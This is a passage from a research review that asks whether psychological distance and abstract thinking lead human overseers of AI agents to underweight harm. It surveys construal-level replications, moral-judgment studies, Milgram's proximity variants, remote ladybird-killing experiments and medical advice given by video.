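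Inattention could have weakened the measured effects. About 17% of participants wrongly answered a multiple-choice question about what they had just been imagining, as did 21.5% in the time experiment. Excluding them hardly changed the estimates, although the interval for time then just included zero. The check may have missed some careless participants who guessed correctly. But for inattention alone to shrink a true effect of 0.92 to 0.08, about nine in ten participants would have had to ignore the instructions.

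Poor translation is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a strong effect. Independent translators checked each version by translating it back into the original language, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effects differed across the 15 languages. If poor translations had hidden a strong effect, laboratories that used the English materials should have found a stronger one than the others did. This comparison can't rule out problems among participants who took the study in English as a second language.

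The objection that the manipulations were too weak is harder to dismiss. In the team's checks, people rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow (d = 0.98) and a 5% chance as much more distant than a 95% chance (d = 1.98). But each person rated a version of the study they had not taken part in, after reading an explanation of what feeling close or distant means. Someone can agree that next year is far away without having felt any distance while choosing a description of brushing their teeth. Still, Liberman and Trope gave their 32 participants almost the same instructions. If those instructions are too weak to create a sense of distance, the large effect in that study is hard to explain.

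The defenders also reanalysed some of the team's data and ran their own new replication, and both showed an effect of time on abstraction. The team's estimate for time was slightly above zero, so the two sides disagree mainly about how large and dependable that effect is.

A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, but it advises against treating the replication as a verdict on the theory. It recommends making the theory's claims and evidence easier to find, combine and reuse, so that researchers can revise the theory as results come in. That could improve future research, but anyone writing an oversight policy now has to decide how far to rely on the effect, and the replication provides almost no evidence of it for space or likelihood.

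### Other attempts to find the effect

The best evidence for the theory comes from a careful study of time. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021), Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood brought 520 students into a laboratory and asked them to think about their lives either one day or one year ahead. The students had to select the correct date and spend a full minute imagining it before filling in the form. After applying exclusion rules fixed in advance, the researchers analysed answers from 485 students. Those thinking a year ahead chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions, compared with 12.60 for those thinking a day ahead (d = 0.276). For "making a list", 54% of the year-ahead group chose "getting organized", compared with 50% of the day-ahead group.

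This effect is more than three times the one in the 78-laboratory study, perhaps because the students had to engage more with the distance. The two results are still compatible. The interval in the student study ran from 0.097 to 0.455, so a true effect a little above 0.1 would fit both. Sánchez and colleagues concluded that the 2015 meta-analysis, which Ledgerwood had also worked on, had probably overestimated the effect. They also listed an unpublished experiment with 897 participants in which distance in time had made people think slightly less abstractly (−0.18).

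Testing the same people in every condition may make a small effect easier to detect, because differences between people no longer affect the comparison. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* describes an experiment that did this. It measured how abstract people's language was and found a significant effect of distance in time.

There was little evidence on likelihood even before the large replication. Of the 310 effects in the 2015 meta-analysis, only eight concerned likelihood, and seven of those came from a single paper by Wakslak and colleagues (2006). *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2020) repeated two of that paper's experiments with 115 and 120 people, where the originals had 20 and 34.

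In one replication, participants learned that they had either a 5% or a 95% chance of having to do a task, then watched a five-minute video of a woman doing it by folding papers and drawing shapes on them. They pressed a key whenever one meaningful action seemed to end and another to begin. The researchers assumed that people who think abstractly divide behaviour into fewer, larger pieces. In the original experiment, people with the 5% chance had marked far fewer actions than those with the 95% chance (d = 1.54). In the replication they marked slightly more, though the difference was not significant. The other experiment, which used visual puzzles, also failed to replicate. The researchers advised against treating likelihood as a psychological distance until there is better evidence.

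These studies were all chosen for their influence, their method or the kind of distance they tested, so a defender of the theory could say they are unrepresentative. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at the SIPS psychology conference, avoided this problem by repeating 20 published studies of the theory chosen at random. It used 2.5 times the original numbers of participants, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen of the studies failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation below 0.10 (a d of about 0.2 at most).

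The theory also makes claims about how distances combine. For example, Maglio, Trope and Liberman proposed that people who already feel far away notice additional distance less. In one of their experiments, students in New York guessed that a seven-mile taxi ride would cost $26.94 in their own city but $21.32 in Los Angeles, as if the same distance seemed shorter there.

Trautmann (2019), in *Distance from a distance*, asked students in the Dutch city of Tilburg the taxi question, using a ride of 2.2 kilometres. On average, they expected to pay €9.28 in Tilburg and €10.59 in distant Groningen. In a second group of 164 students, the averages were €9.59 and €10.21. Neither difference was significant, and both were in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Further tests using gambles and the length of a two-year term of office also found no significant effect.

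The 2015 meta-analysis does not support the idea that the first stretch of distance matters most either, at least for time. The same one-week gap produced a larger difference in abstraction when it began two weeks away than when it began one week away. That pattern depended on three studies with unusually distant starting points, so it can't establish the opposite rule. Still, people setting policy for remote reviewers should not assume that the first few miles have most of the effect on their judgment.

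Trautmann blames part of the trouble on the theory itself, which doesn't specify how far away something must be to count as distant. Its supporters can therefore always attribute a failed experiment to a manipulation that was too weak. The problem is worse for likelihood, because every risk can be described in two ways. A 1% chance that the agent destroys the tax papers is also a 99% chance that it doesn't, and the theory doesn't specify which the overseer will have in mind. Trautmann proposed that the theory's supporters should endorse a standard check that a manipulation has worked, and that researchers should count a result for or against the theory only if the manipulation passes. The 2026 argument over manipulation checks suggests that the field still has no such standard.

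### What a weak link means for an overseer

In the shared-folder example, invented weights of 1.25 and 0.75 led an overseer whose goal was to free up space to approve a clean-up that a neutral overseer would refuse. Suppose shifts of this size correspond to the original effect of time on abstraction, 0.92, and shrink in proportion to it. With an effect of 0.08, the weights would be about 1.02 and 0.98, and the weight on harm, *w*, would be about 0.96. The expected harm of $60 would feel like about $57, which is more than the $40 saving, so the overseer would still refuse. Distance would change the decision only if the expected harm were between $40 and about $42.

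This calculation assumes that distance affects choices only by making people think more abstractly. Soderberg and colleagues also combined about 180 studies of how distance affects people's evaluations, predictions and behaviour, and found a medium-sized effect. Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small effect on abstraction could produce such large effects on choice. Perhaps the effects on choice are exaggerated in the same way as the effects on abstraction, which would fit the audit's results and some failed replications on moral judgement. Or distance may change choices by another route, for instance because people feel less about remote harm or care less about later costs. An overseer could then still underweight distant harm, but getting them to think more concretely might achieve little, and the remedy would have to address feelings or patience.

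In the replications, direct instructions to think abstractly had a large effect on answers to the form, while telling people that something was far away had almost none. An overseer who reads a one-line summary sees an abstract description however near the accountant is. The wording on the screen may therefore influence how overseers think of an action far more than distance does. The replications did not test whether wording also changes what overseers approve, because participants were choosing descriptions of housework and tooth-brushing and had no harm to weigh.

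Likelihood had no reliable effect on abstraction in these tests, so there is little reason for the earlier concern that a summary which makes harm look improbable will also lower *w* by making the overseer think more abstractly.

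## Experiments on how people judge harm described abstractly or from afar

Psychologists have tested how distance and abstract thinking affect judgments of harm. They ask people to read short accounts of wrongs and sacrifices, and vary how remote the events are or how abstractly the reader thinks about them. The results conflict, sometimes even when two laboratories use the same stories.

### The dispute over distant wrongs

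Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) treated a moral principle, such as the ban on incest, as part of the gist of an act, and the circumstances that might excuse the act as details. They therefore expected people to give excuses less weight when an act was distant. Their stories described shocking acts that do nobody any obvious harm: a brother and sister have sex once, using contraception; a family eats its dog after a car kills it; a woman cuts up an old national flag for cleaning rags. In one experiment, 58 people in Israel imagined such events happening either the next day or the next year, and condemned the later ones more harshly. Good deeds with a selfish side, such as a fashion company's gift to the poor that also raises its sales, seemed more virtuous from a distance.

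Gong and Medin (2012) set out to extend this finding and got the reverse. They gave 34 American students a warm-up exercise about staying healthy, without varying the timing of the events to be judged. One group repeatedly answered why they would stay healthy, which leads to ever broader goals, and the other repeatedly answered how, which leads to ever more specific steps. The "how" group then judged more harshly, averaging 3.67 on a scale where 5 was the harshest verdict, compared with 2.55 for the "why" group, a difference of about one standard deviation. When Gong and Medin repeated the original comparison of tomorrow with next year, their 36 students judged the nearer acts more harshly.

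In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to settle the question by repeating three of the Israeli experiments and one of the American ones at Belgrade University. They followed a plan they had registered in advance, then pooled their data with those of the other laboratories. The table gives effects as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. A positive number means distance or abstract thinking made moral judgments more extreme, as the theory predicts.

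| What differed between groups | What they judged | Belgrade: people and effect | All laboratories: people and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events tomorrow or next year | Three wrongs | 116, −0.06 | 210, −0.07 |
| Answering for oneself or as someone else would | Six wrongs | 105, 0.62 | 145, 0.62 |
| Events tomorrow or in a year | Three good deeds | 84, −0.26 | 131, 0.06 |
| Thinking about "how" or "why" beforehand | Four wrongs | 48, −0.68 | 163, −0.34 |

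Distance in time had no consistent effect. The Belgrade data on wrongs fitted no difference only slightly better than some difference, by a ratio of 1.12 to 1, so a modest effect remains possible. Gong and Medin, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, point out that none of the studies of time they discuss had checked whether the later date made people think abstractly.

The result for social distance supports the theory but is of limited use for questions about oversight. Participants in the distant condition thought of a particular person they knew and judged the acts from that person's viewpoint. They may simply have believed that their acquaintances were stricter than themselves. Overseers instead give their own verdict on acts that harm a distant person.

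The "how" and "why" exercise has the most consistent effect of the four. Three research groups in three countries have found that people judge more harshly after the "how" version, which contradicts what the theory's founders had expected. Žeželj and Jokić suggest that thinking about means makes people picture the act vividly and react more emotionally. In a reply published with Gong and Medin's commentary, Eyal, Liberman and Trope proposed that asking why someone did something brings excuses to mind, such as that the siblings loved each other.

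They tested this on 83 students, who were told to consider how the people in the stories had acted, told to consider why, or given no instruction. On a four-point scale, the "why" group reported thinking about the circumstances more than the "how" group did (2.82 against 2.32). They also judged the acts less harshly, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The results for the group without instructions fit the explanation less well, because these students thought about the circumstances as little as the "how" group (2.33) but judged the acts nearly as leniently as the "why" group. This could be chance, since the group had only 24 people. It could also mean that thinking about "how" makes people harsher for a reason unrelated to excuses, as the vividness account predicts.

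Distance may also affect which facts people consider without making them harsher or more lenient overall. *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions* reports no overall difference in how harshly the near and far groups judged a man named Alex. But when Alex had planned the act beforehand, ratings of his responsibility rose by 1.83 points in the far group and 0.83 in the near group. *The Influence of Temporal and Spatial Distance on Moral Judgment*, a study of undergraduates, found that a later date made women's judgments more severe but did not change men's. Spatial distance had no effect on either.

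### Wrongs with victims, in seven societies

How people judge eating a dead dog is a poor guide to how they would judge deleting an accountant's tax papers, because nobody in the dog story loses anything they need. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked about wrongs with clear victims: theft, wife-beating, cheating at market, false rumours, bribing a witness, rape, and striking a friend over an accident. They interviewed 237 adults in Californian cities, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia.

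Fessler and colleagues expected people to react less strongly to remote wrongs, the opposite of what Eyal, Liberman and Trope had predicted. They argue that evolution should have produced this pattern, which they call moral parochialism. Condemning a wrongdoer is risky, since the wrongdoer may have friends, and the rewards, such as a good reputation and protection from similar treatment, come mostly from one's own community.

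Interviewers read each story aloud and asked how good or bad the act was, on a five-point scale. They then repeated the question, asking people to suppose in turn that a local authority had called the act "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven places, people judged the acts less severely when the acts were set long ago or far away. An authority's approval had a clear effect in four of the seven. The shift was strongest among the Ukrainian villagers and weakest among the Fijians, with the Californians in between.

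Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the data and found that most verdicts were no milder for acts that were long ago or far away, although the average verdict was milder. The share that were no milder ranged from 56% to 82% across societies, and between 77% and 98% of verdicts still called the act bad or extremely bad. Piazza and Sousa argue that this shows people mostly treat injustice as wrong everywhere.

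Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that they had predicted weaker condemnation, not approval. If the changes were random, as many people should have hardened their judgments as softened them, but the share who softened was more than nine times as large for distance in time and eleven times as large for distance in space. Piazza and Sousa's percentages imply a ratio closer to three to one across all three questions, so the exact imbalance probably depends on the method of averaging.

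A later study shows the size of the change more clearly. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) asked 69 people in Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul to rate the acts in six of the stories on a nine-point scale, where 1 was extremely bad and 5 was neutral. In Los Angeles, the average rating rose from 1.98 for acts near home to 2.23 for acts in a distant society and 2.31 for acts in the distant past. In Seoul, it rose from 2.01 to 2.61 and 2.64. These increases are roughly 0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations, but people in both cities rated the acts close to the bad end of the scale in every setting.

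Such a shift may not mean a lower *w*, the weight on harm in the approval rule. "Far away" in these interviews meant another society, where customs differ and the victim of a market cheat might have expected to haggle with a liar. Fessler and colleagues could not rule out that participants were judging as the inhabitants of the other place would. A participant could also condemn a distant thief more mildly while caring just as much about the victim's loss, because blaming someone for a harm and wanting to prevent it are separate responses.

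### Distance and the duty to help

An overseer's job is to step in before someone gets hurt, which is closer to helping than to blaming. *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013) describes five experiments on whether people feel less obliged to help strangers in need who are far away. In everyday life, people can usually see nearby victims directly, belong to the same group as them and can help them more effectively. When the experiments separated these factors from distance, distance alone did not change how strongly people thought someone was obliged to help.

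Technology complicates the effect of distance because it lets people act where they are not. In *On having very long arms*, Nagel and Waldmann found that people see a stronger duty to help when the means of helping are close to the victims, even though the helper is far away in every case. They then pooled 20 experiments on the reasons, including failed replications, and concluded that people infer that nearby means will work better and that the helper is more personally involved. An overseer with a stop button for an agent on an accountant's computer has a means of helping close to the files. If the finding applies to such tools, other people may hold the overseer responsible even if the overseer is far away. The participants judged what someone ought to do, so the experiments don't show whether overseers themselves would feel that duty.

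### Sacrificing one person to save several

Approving an AI action often means accepting one party's loss for a larger gain. Moral psychologists study an extreme version of this tradeoff, in which killing one person would save five. People make a consequentialist choice if they sacrifice the one because the result is better, and follow a moral norm if they refuse because killing is wrong in itself.

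Aguilar, Brussino and Fernandez Dols (2013), in *Psychological distance increases uncompromising consequentialism*, argued that distance makes goals more prominent and helps people ignore the immediate effects of pursuing them. In three experiments that created distance in different ways, participants who felt more distant were more likely to choose to kill innocent people for a valued end. Eyal, Liberman and Trope's prediction about incest and flags differs because they treated the moral rule as the gist, whereas Aguilar and colleagues treated the goal as the gist. An overseer who approves a harmful clean-up to free up space is in a situation more like the one Aguilar and colleagues studied.

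More recent experiments suggest that feelings play a role. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, reports two experiments by Federica Alfeo, Antonietta Curci and Tiziana Lanciano, who showed people a runaway-train scene on a computer from a first-person view. In the first, with 261 participants, fewer people chose to sacrifice one person to save five when they had to push the victim than when they had to pull a lever that opened a trapdoor. Because pushing is a different act as well as a closer one, the second experiment, with 46 participants, always used the lever and changed only how far away the victim appeared. People again chose the sacrifice more often when the victim was farther away. Participants reported the most guilt, shame and regret when the victim was close, but the time they took to decide hardly varied. These results fit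 the view that people react less emotionally to distant harm, although participants reported their feelings only after choosing.

Amit and Greene (2012), in *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means*, traced such refusals to mental images. People who remembered images better than words were more likely to reject killing one person to save others. Participants rejected it less often when a visual memory task occupied their imagination, but a verbal task did not have this effect. In a third experiment, participants pictured the person who would be killed more than the people who would be saved, which suggests why mental images led to refusals. Vivid images can therefore make people more cautious by making the harm clearer than the benefit, and an overseer who pictured both equally clearly might not become more cautious.

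These choices are also weaker evidence of underweighting than they seem. Saving five lives at the expense of one certain death gives *b* = 5, *p* = 1 and *h* = 1, so the approval rule favors the sacrifice unless *w* is at least 5. Someone whose *w* falls from 6 to 4 because the victim is far away will switch to sacrificing but still count a death they cause four times as heavily as a death they prevent. In the shared folder example, an overseer approves the bad deletion only if *w* drops below two thirds. People who refuse to kill on principle may not be weighing anything, and the rule does not describe them.

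### Named victims and statistics

The identifiable victim effect is the best-known reason to think that people care less about harm shown as a count on a dashboard than about harm to a particular person. The effect is hard to test because a named victim usually comes with a face and a story, and people may be responding to that extra information. *Helping a Victim or Helping THE Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoided this problem by varying whether the victim had already been chosen. In a laboratory game, players who kept their money could give some to players who had lost theirs. They gave more when the loser had already been drawn than when the draw was still to come, though they knew nothing about the loser in either case. In a field study, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already selected a family from a list than when it had yet to select one from the same list.

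The effect looks small across the wider literature. In their meta-analysis *The identifiable victim effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping (a d of about 0.1). Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed those data in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. They then ran a new version of a 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people, who read either about one needy child or statistics about a famine. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in how much people said they would give.

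The new version used hypothetical donations and did not repeat the 2003 game, so that game, with its cleaner design, is still evidence of a real but slight preference. Maier and colleagues suggest that the striking result is how little people respond to scale, since they offer about as much for one child as for many. This resembles the psychic numbing that Slovic describes. Putting the accountant's name beside a count of 1,240 would not make an overseer more sensitive to the number.

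### The unknown bystander

In most of these studies, participants know what the harm is, but overseers often have to make assumptions about it because the screen leaves things out. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch studied such assumptions in *What I don’t know can hurt you*, which reports five experiments with 2,204 people. In the first, 464 Americans considered a scenario in which a US pilot in Iraq has followed an Islamic State (ISIS) chemical weapons maker to a farmhouse. A missile would kill both the weapons maker and a second person inside.

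When the second person was another ISIS soldier, 77.9% of participants said the pilot should fire, compared with 24.2% when he was an innocent farmer. When participants learned that nothing was known about him, 58.5% favoured firing, compared with 31.8% when he was a farmer who profited from the war. A repeat with 271 people four years later found a similar pattern, with 49% in favour of firing when nothing was known about the second person.

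Danielson and colleagues then asked 93 people who they thought the unknown person was, though the story gave no evidence about whether the person belonged to ISIS. Sixty-one per cent said another member of ISIS, and on average people put the chance of this at 58%. The average estimate was 71% among those who wanted to fire and 46% among those who did not.

This is a mistake about *p*, or at least a convenient guess made where facts are missing, and people can make it without caring any less about civilians. If the bystander is certainly a farmer, firing kills one innocent person. If there is a 58% chance that he is a soldier, the expected number of innocent deaths is 0.42. A person with the same *w* throughout could refuse in the first case and approve in the second.

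In another experiment that supports this reading, researchers told 297 people the exact chance that the bystander belonged to ISIS, and support for firing rose with that chance. When the chance was 50%, 40% of participants supported firing. But 30% still did when he was certainly a civilian, so beliefs about his identity cannot explain every vote to fire. Some participants who accepted the bombing explained that it would save more lives than it took. Support in the experiments was also lower in Britain than in the United States, which Danielson and colleagues attribute to different attitudes to total war. People who accept total war see enemy civilians as legitimate targets, so they do give less weight to civilian deaths.

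People may also have first decided to fire and then convinced themselves that the man was an enemy. To test whether loyalty to their own side was responsible, the researchers ran a study with 203 people that compared the real war with one between two fictional countries. Support for firing did not differ significantly between the two versions. In both, about half said that the bystander was a combatant, fewer than the 61% found earlier, though the average estimate of the chance that he was one was still about 56%. The tendency to assume guilt therefore looks real but mild, and whether it appears seems to depend on how researchers ask about it.

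The bias toward suspecting that someone is an enemy fighter may not appear in office work. The more general lesson is that people fill in details missing from a description. In the shared folder example, "Remove stale temporary files" leaves out whose files they are, and an overseer may assume without noticing that they belong to nobody, which is the most reassuring possibility.

### From single verdicts to professional review

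Nearly all these participants gave between one and seven verdicts in a single sitting, on invented cases, with nothing at stake. Fessler and colleagues also quizzed participants on each story and reread it to anyone who had misunderstood. That makes sense for measuring moral judgement, but it removes the main ways a working overseer goes wrong. No participant could skim the fiftieth request of the day, decide after a month of harmless approvals that checking was pointless, or choose whether to open the full list. Scenario studies therefore can't show whether an effect of distance would fade as the work became routine or grow as reviewers got tired. They also record what people say they would do, and experiments that measure behaviour can check whether people actually do it.

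The closest test on professional reviewers used auditors, whose job is to question what a company reports about itself. In *Construal instructions and professional skepticism in evaluating complex estimates*, Rasso (2015) gave auditors different instructions for documenting evidence about an estimate that was hard to verify. Those told to think about the evidence broadly and abstractly became more sceptical than those told to focus on its specifics.

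This result agrees with the prediction that abstract thinking makes people more careful when their task is to find problems. The auditors' different task may explain why the result seems to conflict with the moral experiments, where milder verdicts followed "why" questions. The auditors had to decide whether to believe a figure, and thinking broadly may have helped them notice that separate pieces of evidence did not fit together. If so, the instruction improved their estimate of *p* without changing their concern about harm. The auditors also had the evidence in front of them, whereas an overseer who thinks just as broadly about a one-line summary has no other evidence to compare it with.

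## Experiments in which people harm or advise others through a screen

Some experiments measure what people do to someone beside them, in another room or on a screen, rather than only asking for their opinions. Participants have given what they thought were electric shocks, crushed what they took to be live insects, recommended medical treatments and divided real money. In the best-known experiments, which Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, the participant and the other person were separated by a wall instead of the screen that later researchers used.

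### Milgram's shocks, near and far

Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer acted as a "teacher" and tested a "learner", who was really an actor. An experimenter told the teacher to punish every wrong answer with a stronger shock, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. In the standard version, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, the teacher could not see the learner but heard his recorded cries of pain.

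Milgram ran 23 versions in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten records.

| Version | Teachers who went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, does not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, cries out (standard version) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
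| Someone else gives the shocks while the teacher reads the questions | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Experimenter leaves the room and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Teacher chooses the strength of each shock | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Hearing the learner cry out made almost no difference, while sharing a room with him lowered obedience by more than a third. With 40 people in each group, that drop is only just distinguishable from chance, and the further drop when teachers held his hand could be due to chance. But Haslam and colleagues pooled data on 740 people from 21 versions of the experiment and found that teachers closer to the learner obeyed less often, even after allowing for the other differences between versions.

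Distance from the learner mattered mainly when someone was giving orders. When teachers could choose the shock strength themselves, all but one stopped short of the maximum, although the learner was in the next room. Obedience also fell when the experimenter left. An overseer who works from home is far from both the employer and the people an AI system affects, and this evidence suggests that distance from the employer could make it easier to refuse orders.

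Of the shock experiments, the version in which someone else gave the shocks is the most like AI oversight, because an agent, not the overseer, carries out an action such as a deletion. Nearly all the participants, who played teachers, continued to the end. They had less control than an overseer does, because they only read out the questions, whereas an agent that needs approval cannot act until the overseer gives it. Later experiments on delegating dishonest tasks to AI are closer to AI oversight in this respect.

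A relationship with the learner may have some of the same effect on obedience as being in the same room. Teachers seldom went to the maximum shock with a friend or relative, though that version had only 20 participants. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) reports that people may also obey less when they have taught the learner and not just tested him.

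### Whether the teachers believed it

Many critics doubt that Milgram's teachers thought they were hurting anyone. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions, teachers who fully believed the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. Most of the obedient teachers in these conversations said they had carried on because they thought nobody was being harmed.

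Other researchers disagree. A team that reanalysed Milgram's data reports in Scientific American that when he revealed the deception and asked teachers whether they had believed the shocks were real, the overwhelming majority said yes. Participants gave both sets of answers after the experiment, and someone who has just pressed a 450-volt switch to shock a stranger has an obvious reason to say they never believed the shocks were real.

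This dispute affects how to interpret the effect of proximity. A teacher who cannot see the learner may more easily suspect a trick. If so, the wall could have increased obedience by lowering *p*, the apparent chance of harm, without changing how much the teachers cared about hurting people.

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) removed the doubt by telling participants that the learner, a woman behind a transparent partition, was computer-generated. *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience* reports that 23 participants could see and hear her throughout. Another 11 saw and spoke to her at first, but then a curtain came down and they communicated only by text. All 11 gave every shock, while six of the 23 quit early. Participants who could see her throughout also showed more stress.

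The result is only suggestive, because all six people who quit would have been in the visible group about 7.5% of the time even if the curtain had made no difference. But if the difference is real, it cannot be due to beliefs about harm. Participants learned nothing about anyone's suffering from the learner's protests, and some of them stopped anyway.

Recordings of Milgram's original sessions may help explain why the learner's cries had so little effect. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports on work by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, who listened to 136 sessions. Each shock was supposed to follow a five-step procedure that included reading the question, announcing the voltage and giving the correct answer. Teachers who continued to the final shock broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shocks, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually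 refused. Most often, they read the next question while the learner was still screaming, so he could not hear it.

The teachers may have been trying to drown out the learner's cries or rushing to finish the session, and a recording cannot show which. Either way, they could hear the cries and did not stop to listen. An overseer who dismisses a warning to reach the next request does something similar. The experimenter rarely corrected the teachers for this. Haslam and colleagues note that he often departed from the script himself, sometimes pressing people harder than Milgram's published description allowed.

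### Killing ladybirds by video

Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, wondered whether military drones make killing easier. He and his colleagues (2017) chose ladybirds as victims because people tend to like them. They recruited more than 330 students to test a machine that supposedly ground up insects for dye or biological samples, according to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017).

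Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that 317 participants were each given ten ladybirds in clear plastic capsules. They had to kill at least two, "so that we have a good test", but could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from another room, where they saw and heard it over a video link. Half of this remote group thought the machine was nearby in California, and half thought it was across the country in Virginia. The machine was fake and did not kill any ladybirds.

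Students in a different room killed significantly more ladybirds than those beside the machine. But among the remote students, it made no significant difference whether they thought the machine was in California or Virginia. Rutchick told CSUN Today that this surprised him. He and his colleagues concluded that the effect was "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance".

If caution declined steadily with distance, adding more than two thousand miles should have mattered far more than moving from one room to another. Once the machine was in another room, students no longer had the insects in front of them, and this was equally true when it was in Virginia. Construal-level theory could still explain the result if nearly all of the effect of distance comes at the start, as Maglio, Trope and Liberman suggested, but Trautmann's attempts to reproduce that pattern failed.

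Members of the same group repeated the experiment and measured several possible explanations (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026, *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*). They analysed results from 205 students, after excluding ten who had not believed the ladybirds were dying. Beyond the two ladybirds they had to kill, students in the same room killed 4.37 more on average, and those in a different room killed 4.96 more. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (d = 0.18, 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.46).

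The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40. If the true effect is 0.18, a study would need almost 1,000 people to have the same chance of detecting it. The new result is therefore compatible with no effect on killing, a small effect, or a moderate one.

Remote students did feel less bad about the killing, averaging 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.91 for students in the same room (d = 0.42). The 2017 experiment had found the reverse, with a significant difference in killing but none in feeling. Katz and colleagues found that students who felt worse killed fewer, and that this could statistically account for the small difference in killing between the rooms. But students reported their feelings only afterward, so those who killed more may have talked themselves into minding less.

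Abstract thinking, one of the explanations the researchers tested, found no more support here than in the large replications. Students in the two rooms were about equally likely to say that they had focused on the big picture, and they did not differ significantly in how vivid the task felt or how far they thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They differed in how distant they felt from the machine and the insects (d = 0.59), but this is less informative than it seems, because students who said that a machine in another room felt further away may have been reporting its physical distance.

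The ladybird experiments come closer than Milgram's to measuring *w*. Everyone who remained in the analysis thought that each press of the switch would kill an insect, and the video link showed it happening, so neither *p* nor the size of the harm should have differed much between rooms. If remote students really do kill more, the same known harm probably influences their decisions less. They could also kill more because they have less discomfort to avoid over video, whereas someone in the same room may stop because crushing a ladybird two feet away disgusts them.

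It is uncertain how well findings about killing insects apply to harming people. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* argues that killing insects poses a genuine moral conflict and, unlike a non-lethal shock, cannot be undone, though it is probably much less distressing than hurting a person. How people see the victim may also matter. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, notes that earlier studies found violence more acceptable to people who saw the victim as less than human, as Bandura's account would predict. But weaknesses in those studies leave it uncertain whether one causes the other.

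### Medical advice by video

Most overseers have to weigh a benefit against a risk on someone else's behalf. Participants did the same in an experiment reported in *Making Decisions From a Distance* (Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish, 2015). They met a young woman, either across a table or by video, who asked them for advice on two medical decisions. She was an actor, but the researchers introduced her as another participant in the same city.

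Her first decision was between two treatments for an abnormality in her abdominal wall. One was painless but left a 20–25% chance that she would need treatment again. The other almost ruled out a recurrence but would be very painful and done without an anaesthetic. Her second decision was whether to add a drug to her allergy treatment. The drug had an 85% chance of giving her two more years without symptoms and a 15% chance of giving her two fewer.

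Overall, people gave much the same advice by video as in person. The researchers found a difference only when they divided participants by self-construal, which is how people define themselves and is unrelated to construal level. People with an interdependent self-construal define themselves through their relationships, while those with an independent one define themselves through their own qualities and achievements.

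| Advice | Interdependent, in person | Interdependent, by video | Independent, in person | Independent, by video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the painful, effective treatment | 44% | 91% | 91% | 84% |
| Add the risky drug | 66% | 100% | 66% | 47% |

The result for interdependent people is striking but fragile. Of the 74 people who started, the researchers excluded 28 who either suspected that the woman was an actor or failed an attention check. If people found her more convincing in one setting than the other, these exclusions could have made the groups differ in ways unrelated to video. The remaining 46 were split into four groups of 11 or 12 on average, so one person's choice would shift a group's percentage by about nine points, and the jump from 44% to 91% amounts to about five people.

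The labels are also questionable. The researchers asked separate questions about interdependence and independence, but they sorted participants by their independence scores alone and treated the lower half as interdependent. Someone can score low on enjoying "being unique" without caring much about relationships. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance.

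Even if the effect is real, video may not have made the advice worse. With the allergy drug, the woman would on average gain 1.7 years (85% of two) and lose 0.3 (15% of two). Under the approval rule, an adviser who refuses it must give a lost year more than five times the weight of a gained one. A third of the people who met her in person advised against the drug, so if anything it was the in-person advisers who departed from a neutral weighing. The painful treatment is harder to judge, because nobody can say how much agony is worth enduring to avoid a one-in-four chance of more treatment. An adviser who is less moved by her distress could give good advice about the drug and bad advice about the painful treatment.

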